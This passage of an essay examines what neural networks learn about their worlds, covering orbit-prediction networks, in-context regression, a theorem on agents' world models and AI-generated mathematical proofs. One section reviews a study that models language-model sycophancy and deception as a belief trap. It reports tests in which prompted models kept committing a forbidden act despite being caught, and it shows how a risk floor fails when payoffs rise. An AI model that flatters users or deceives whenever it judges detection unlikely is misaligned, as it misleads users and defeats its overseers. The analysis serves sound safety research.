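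The 0.86 figure is good evidence of a problem, but it comes from a linear probe of the network's first step. Researchers also had trouble finding the board in Othello-GPT with early probes, until they tried other categories. Liu and colleagues accept that the orbit network could store positions in a nonlinear form. The network must have recovered the positions somewhere to forecast so well, though perhaps not in a form that helped it learn a law of force.

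### Ellipses or forces

Using bins prevented the network from ever predicting a position beyond 50 AU, but Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better than giving it the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network forecasts many steps ahead, small errors grow because it uses its own predictions as data. Bins correct some of these errors by restricting each prediction to a fixed list of positions. With ordinary numbers there is no such restriction, and the simulated planet often falls into the sun or flies off to infinity.

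Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to forecast from slightly wrong data. With the right amount of noise, models using ordinary numbers did better than models using bins for every amount of training data they tried.

The researchers then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network takes as input. They used linear probes to look in its activations for the shape and direction of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account, and for the gravitational force, as in Newton's.

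| Past positions visible | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit a curve to the past and extend it. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, as a standard approximation shows:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. The acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, as long as the sun never changes.

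Liu and colleagues fixed the sun at the centre and gave it the same mass in every simulation, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity, but a network would need at least a third to work out the pull of a star of unknown mass. The short-context network had therefore learned how the force varies with position around one particular sun, which is only part of Newton's law.

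The two teams also used different tests. One used linear probes to show that the force can be read from the network's activations, while the other used an inductive bias probe to examine whether a network relies on such quantities in a new task. The taxi network shows that a network can do well on the first kind of test and still behave badly.

### A choice of coding, or a habit of taking shortcuts

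Liu and colleagues make a convincing case that the coding and the long context contributed a lot to the orbit network's failure. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* goes further and says that without suitable inductive biases "it is impossible to learn". This is too strong, because by their own formula the error in the map falls as the data grow, even if progress slowed in the largest experiments.

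Models can also improve with the bins in place. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. When both versions received velocities and masses as inputs, the gain was smaller and appeared in only three of five runs.

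After training on 25 true forces per orbit, the ordinary network predicted forces whose directions had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Another version coded positions relative to the star and also had to predict how its internal state would change from one moment to the next. It reached 0.54, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees. This is better but still far from Newton's law, and the comparison uses only one pretrained network of each kind.

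The coding cannot explain the results in the other worlds. Othello's 60 squares suit 60 tokens, and the line of lily pads needs only three, yet the networks still generalised poorly. Even in the orbit experiments, the network with accurate coordinates and a long context learned ellipses rather than forces. The networks learned whatever predicts the next token, and represented the rest less well, in enough different settings to call this a general tendency of this kind of training. How much harm it does depends on the data and the design, as the random-walk taxi network shows. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) similarly reports that larger networks that forecast physical systems generalise under some conditions but not others.

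Next-token prediction is a designer's choice, so in a sense both explanations trace the problem to the designer. They differ in how much the designer would need to know to fix it. Anybody might guess that nearby positions should have similar codes. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew the form of Newton's law, and Christou and colleagues added angular momentum because physicists already knew that it stays constant. The same choices could make a different network fail. For example, Othello-GPT could not work out the board from the last two moves, because the colours of the discs depend on the whole game.

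Engineers who did not know the law could try several context lengths and keep the one that gave the most accurate forecasts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, they would have chosen a long one. The networks that learned ellipses made more accurate forecasts than those that learned forces, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

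## Whether language models can consider possibilities their training left out

The orbit and taxi networks each learned from records of one narrow domain, in a code that suited only that domain. A large language model learns from text about almost everything, and its tokens include single characters and parts of words. It can therefore spell out any sentence, and its outcome space includes almost everything people can put into words. For example, it can write "the road is closed" even if its training text never mentioned a closed road.

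It is easy to confuse what a network could represent with what its training makes likely and what it can reach while somebody is using it. A model that can write a sentence may still give it so little probability that the sentence never comes up. But a user can add new facts to the model's context, the text it reads before answering. The model can also reason at length, writing down intermediate results and reading them back, and it can use tools, for example to run a program it has written.

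Suppose we give a language model the coin agent's two hypotheses, 0.3 and 0.6, and a record of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The model could run a standard statistical test and answer that neither hypothesis fits, which the coin agent could never do. But the missing hypothesis here, a fair coin, is a familiar idea. It is harder to know what a model will do when its training text did not contain the missing hypothesis.

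### Learning a rule from examples in the context

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their context, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the model does something like Bayesian inference. Its training gives it a prior over tasks, and the examples shift probability towards the tasks that fit them. If this account were complete, a model could not infer a task missing from its training data, just as the coin agent could not infer the value 0.5 that was missing from its hypotheses.

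In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this account on a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answer. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed weights and added up the results, plus some noise. A small transformer received up to 16 examples from one rule and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed number of rules at random, trained the network on 128 million sequences generated from those rules alone, then tested it on rules it had not been trained on.

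They compared the network with two ideal learners. One applies Bayes' theorem but considers only the training rules. The other, ridge regression, allows every rule of this form and gives smaller weights a higher prior probability. Suppose each rule had one weight instead of eight, the training rules had weights of 1 and 4, and the true weight was 2. After ten examples with an input of 1 and an output of 2, the learner that considers only the training rules would be practically certain that the weight is 1. With the noise level from the experiment, ridge regression would estimate 1.95.

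With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the learner that considers only those rules, so it did very well on them and badly on new ones. With more rules it began to beat that learner on new tasks, and with about 33,000 it came close to ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of training rules by training on more sequences without adding any rules. With about 1,000 to 16,000 rules, the extra data made the network less like ridge regression, but with about 33,000 or more, it made the network more like ridge regression, even on rules that weren't in its training data.

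The network's ability to learn rules outside its training set is surprising because training never rewarded it. A learner that considers only the training rules has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The network was less accurate than that learner on those tasks but was a better general learner. It also beat a learner that allowed for some variation around each training rule, so it had not just memorized the training rules imprecisely.

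The threshold depends on the design. It roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, a modest increase given how fast the variety of possible rules grows. A smaller network crossed it between 2,000 and 4,000 rules. Penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

So a transformer can consider tasks that were not on its training list. But the "new" rules in this experiment were still weighted sums of eight inputs. The network learned to generalise to new rules of this form, and nothing in the results suggests that it would have recognised a rule of another form, such as one that multiplies two inputs together. Raventós and colleagues think that language models may likewise handle many tasks quite unlike their training text, but they note that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks or measure its variety.

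### What a capable agent must have learned

The orbit network predicted planets' paths well without learning Newton's law, which suggests that a network can succeed with shortcuts. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

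The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a switch starts a machine with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is to press the switch 100 times and have the machine start either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. An ideal agent picks the more probable one, so it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards. Someone who cannot see inside the agent can infer from where its choice changes that it expects the switch to work about 30 times in 100.

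Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability, then

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can achieve in order, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error for the switch is at most about 0.05, and it shrinks as the agent can achieve longer goals. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. The taxi networks that learned from shortest routes failed after detours, so they were not capable agents in this sense and are not a counterexample.

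Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered a model with a low average error.

The guarantee may not cover rare events. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the same formula allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that a capable agent may therefore not need to learn such transitions at all.

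The theorem also takes the list of states as given, and both the goals and the model that the researchers recover use that list. If the list records only whether the machine is on or off, the recovered model cannot describe a machine that is overheating. If overheating affects whether the switch works, "on" and "off" no longer determine the chances of what happens next, so the theorem doesn't apply.

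*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. It also shows that the result holds for agents competent at far fewer goals. Both versions assume that the environment has a finite number of states. They concern what an agent must learn about the states on a given list, and neither addresses whether the agent could add a state to that list.

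### A belief that evidence cannot raise

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that some persistent faults of language models, such as flattery, fabrication and deception, arise because the models cannot consider certain possibilities. They analyze these faults using Berk-Nash equilibrium, the stable point that the seller with two prices reaches.

In their model of deception, an agent can behave honestly or commit a forbidden act. The act pays well if nobody detects it and badly if somebody does. The agent knows the payoffs but has to learn the risk. The act looks worthwhile if the agent believes the risk is below

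critical risk = (payoff if undetected − honest payoff) / (payoff if undetected − payoff if caught)

Suppose the act is worth 10 if undetected and −10 if caught, and honesty is worth 5. The critical risk is then 5/20, or 0.25. If the true risk is 0.4, the act is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, so the agent would do better by being honest.

Now suppose the agent can only believe that its risk of being caught is between 0.05 and 0.2. It commits the act repeatedly and is caught four times in ten. The evidence raises its belief to 0.2, the closest value it can consider. At 0.2 the act seems to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so the agent keeps committing it. The table compares this agent with two others.

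| Risks the agent can believe in | Belief after many attempts | Value it expects from the act | What it does in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 | Keeps committing the act |
| 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | Stops if it has tried the act often enough |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | It makes no attempts | At most 4 | Never tries the act |

Better detection would not stop the agent in the top row, because its belief would stay at 0.2 even if the true risk rose to 0.9. Xu and colleagues conclude that the range of possible beliefs governs deception, not the size of the penalty, but their own formula doesn't support the part about penalties. If the penalty for being caught rises from 10 to 20, the critical risk falls to 5/30, or about 0.17. The agent still believes the risk is 0.2, but it now expects only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the act, so it stops.

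In their model of flattery, or sycophancy, a user states a false belief, and the agent can agree or correct it. The agent assumes that the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to one, so it cannot consider that users might usually approve of both. Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 80 per cent of corrections. An agent that always agrees learns the 60 per cent rate, infers that corrections would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects likewise keeps correcting. If users approve of each action less than half the time, taking either one makes the other look better, so the agent switches back and forth.

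### Tests on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Each language model played 50 rounds at a time, with the results of its last ten rounds in its context.

In the sycophancy test, users made claims such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected them, then received a score of 0 or 1. The researchers fixed the chance of a 1 for each action and told the model only to maximise its score and look at what had earned it. The results matched the theory. When corrections earned a 1 more than half the time and agreement less than half, the models almost always corrected the user. When both earned a 1 more than half the time, some runs settled on agreement and others on correction. When both earned a 1 less than half the time, the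 models switched between them most often.

It also matches a simpler explanation, in which the language models could represent the truth all along but explored too little and forgot too quickly. For example, a learner with no missing hypothesis might estimate each action's success rate separately, assume 50 per cent for any action missing from its last ten rounds, and always pick the action with the higher estimate. If both actions usually earn a 1, it stays with the one it started with, because that estimate is above 50 per cent. If neither usually does, it tries one, gets a poor result, and switches to the other. By the time it switches back, its record of the first action has disappeared.

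A different record would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the context contained 90 agreements, of which 54 earned a 1, and 10 corrections, of which 8 did. A learner that assumes the two rates add up to one would choose to agree, because it would count the 54 successful agreements and the 2 failed corrections as 56 of 100 results in favour of agreement. A learner that estimates the rates separately would get 60 per cent for agreement and 80 per cent for correction, and would choose to correct.

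In the deception test, deception was worth 100 if undetected and −100 if caught, and honesty was worth 10. The critical risk of being caught was therefore 0.45, above which honesty was the better choice. The prompts in this test dictated the models' beliefs about the risk. One prompt told the language model that it was optimistic, that it put the risk below 10 per cent, and that it "rarely" updated this estimate, even after failures. Models given this prompt deceived almost every time, even when they were always caught. Another prompt told models that the risk was above 90 per cent, and they almost never deceived, even when there was no risk.

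These results show that the language models followed their instructions despite plain evidence to the contrary. They provide very little evidence about which risks the models could believe in without those instructions, because the researchers included no condition in which the models could form their own estimate.

The closest was a third prompt, which told the language model to estimate the risk from its record but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. This limit should do no harm, because it never moves an estimate across 45 per cent. But the language models often kept committing the act when the true risk was above 45 per cent. Their short record may be part of the reason, since ten honest rounds in a row would erase all evidence that they had ever been caught.

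The sycophancy test therefore leaves open whether the models have a limit of their own. In the deception test, the limit came from the prompt. That result still matters in practice, because a designer can confine a very flexible model with a single sentence, and the model may then behave much like the seller.

Xu and colleagues want designers to use such confinement deliberately, so that an agent cannot believe that a forbidden act is safe. They suggest, for example, a separate risk module that cannot output a risk below a set level. The agent in the bottom row of the table has this protection, but whether it works depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for an undetected act rises from 10 to 30, the critical risk becomes 25/40, or 0.625. The agent cannot believe the risk is above 0.6, so it commits the act. The designer would therefore have to foresee the largest payoff the agent will ever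 be able to get from a forbidden act.

### The Unique Games proof

The mathematics that language models produced in 2026 is much better evidence of which ideas they can reach. The most relevant case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

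Suppose somebody has to choose a colour for each of thousands of towns, and every road between two towns has a rule by which the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some choice of colours satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one town, following the roads to colour the rest, and trying another first colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, finding a choice that satisfies just 1 per cent of the rules is NP-hard even if some choice satisfies 99 per cent of them.

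On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an unreleased model, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards such a proof for many years, read it that evening. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her as writing in messages that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a "crazy recursive construction".

Proofs of this kind write down a possible solution using an error-correcting code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a checker detect mistakes from a few symbols. Moshkovitz says the new code is neither the "long code" nor the "short code", both already known to researchers. She had expected a proof to use a third, more natural code, and still thinks such a proof may exist.

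So an expert who knew the existing constructions well did not recognise this one. Her verdict is a first impression, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far. Once they understand them, they may find that the code combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

Mathematicians had already thought of looking for a new code. Three weeks earlier, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT had published a proof of a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they too used a new error-correcting code. The AI model, like Minzer's team, found a new code but did not have to come up with the concept of a code, which specialists already had. Most mathematical invention works this way, so this is hardly an objection to calling the code new.

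In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, a question from 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the work innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. The model's contribution was to connect these existing ideas to the problem.

The October release also included an answer to the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. The problem is whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Aaronson reports that the model answered yes and that most experts had expected no, so whatever expert opinion the model had absorbed did not stop it from reaching the opposite conclusion.

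The model's outcome space always included these proofs. A program that printed every possible string and passed each one to Lean would eventually print the Unique Games proof too, though not in the lifetime of the universe. The achievement was finding the proof among so many alternatives, so the results are evidence about what training makes likely and what long reasoning can reach. They are also strong evidence against the view that a language model can only repeat or lightly rearrange its training text.

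They also illustrate the worry that the SmartVault's predictor might rely on concepts people don't have. Moshkovitz calls the new code "alien craziness" and says the paper is impossible to read without an AI's help. People can check that the proof is correct without yet having the idea it depends on.

### From conjectures to open-ended worlds

A conjecture is stated precisely, so anyone who works on it knows that there is a question and what would count as an answer. Khot had supplied both in 2002. At Uber, the difficulty was that no designer had asked how the software would treat a person who crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The hypothesis is simple enough for a child to understand, and a language model could certainly have written it down.

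Mathematics also has a language in which people can define every new object in terms of old ones. However strange the new code is, it has a definition in Lean, and its other properties follow by logic. In this respect it is like one more program in AIXI's hypothesis space. A new physical cause is different, because thinking of it does not show that it exists. Somebody has to make observations, and the instrument they need may not have been invented.

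Strange ideas are easy to test in Lean, a proof checker, because it rejects constructions that do not work. An agent with a strange idea about customers or pedestrians has to wait for evidence, and some ways of getting that evidence are dangerous. Without a checker, an agent that thinks of many new possibilities may also believe too many of them, which would be a different fault from the one in the earlier cases.

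Even in mathematics, a person still has to confirm that a formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, because Lean verifies only that the statement follows from the axioms. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs a library of formal proofs, says this requires human experts to read the code. He adds that some of the October formalisations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself. The diamond maximizer's designers had the same kind of problem with carbon-14.

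For open-ended worlds, then, the mathematics establishes more about what a model can come up with once it is looking than about whether it will notice that something is missing. Even in an ordinary setting, a model may be able to do the first but fail to do the second. Suppose a shop gives a language model the seller's pricing problem and the sales at each price. If the model looked for an explanation of her poor sales at the high price, it could easily suggest that demand falls more steeply than she allows. But if the prompt states her ranges for a and b as facts, the model may keep to those ranges, as the models in the deception test kept to a risk below 10 per cent. It would then go on making her mistake, even though it could have suggested the steeper fall in demand if asked.
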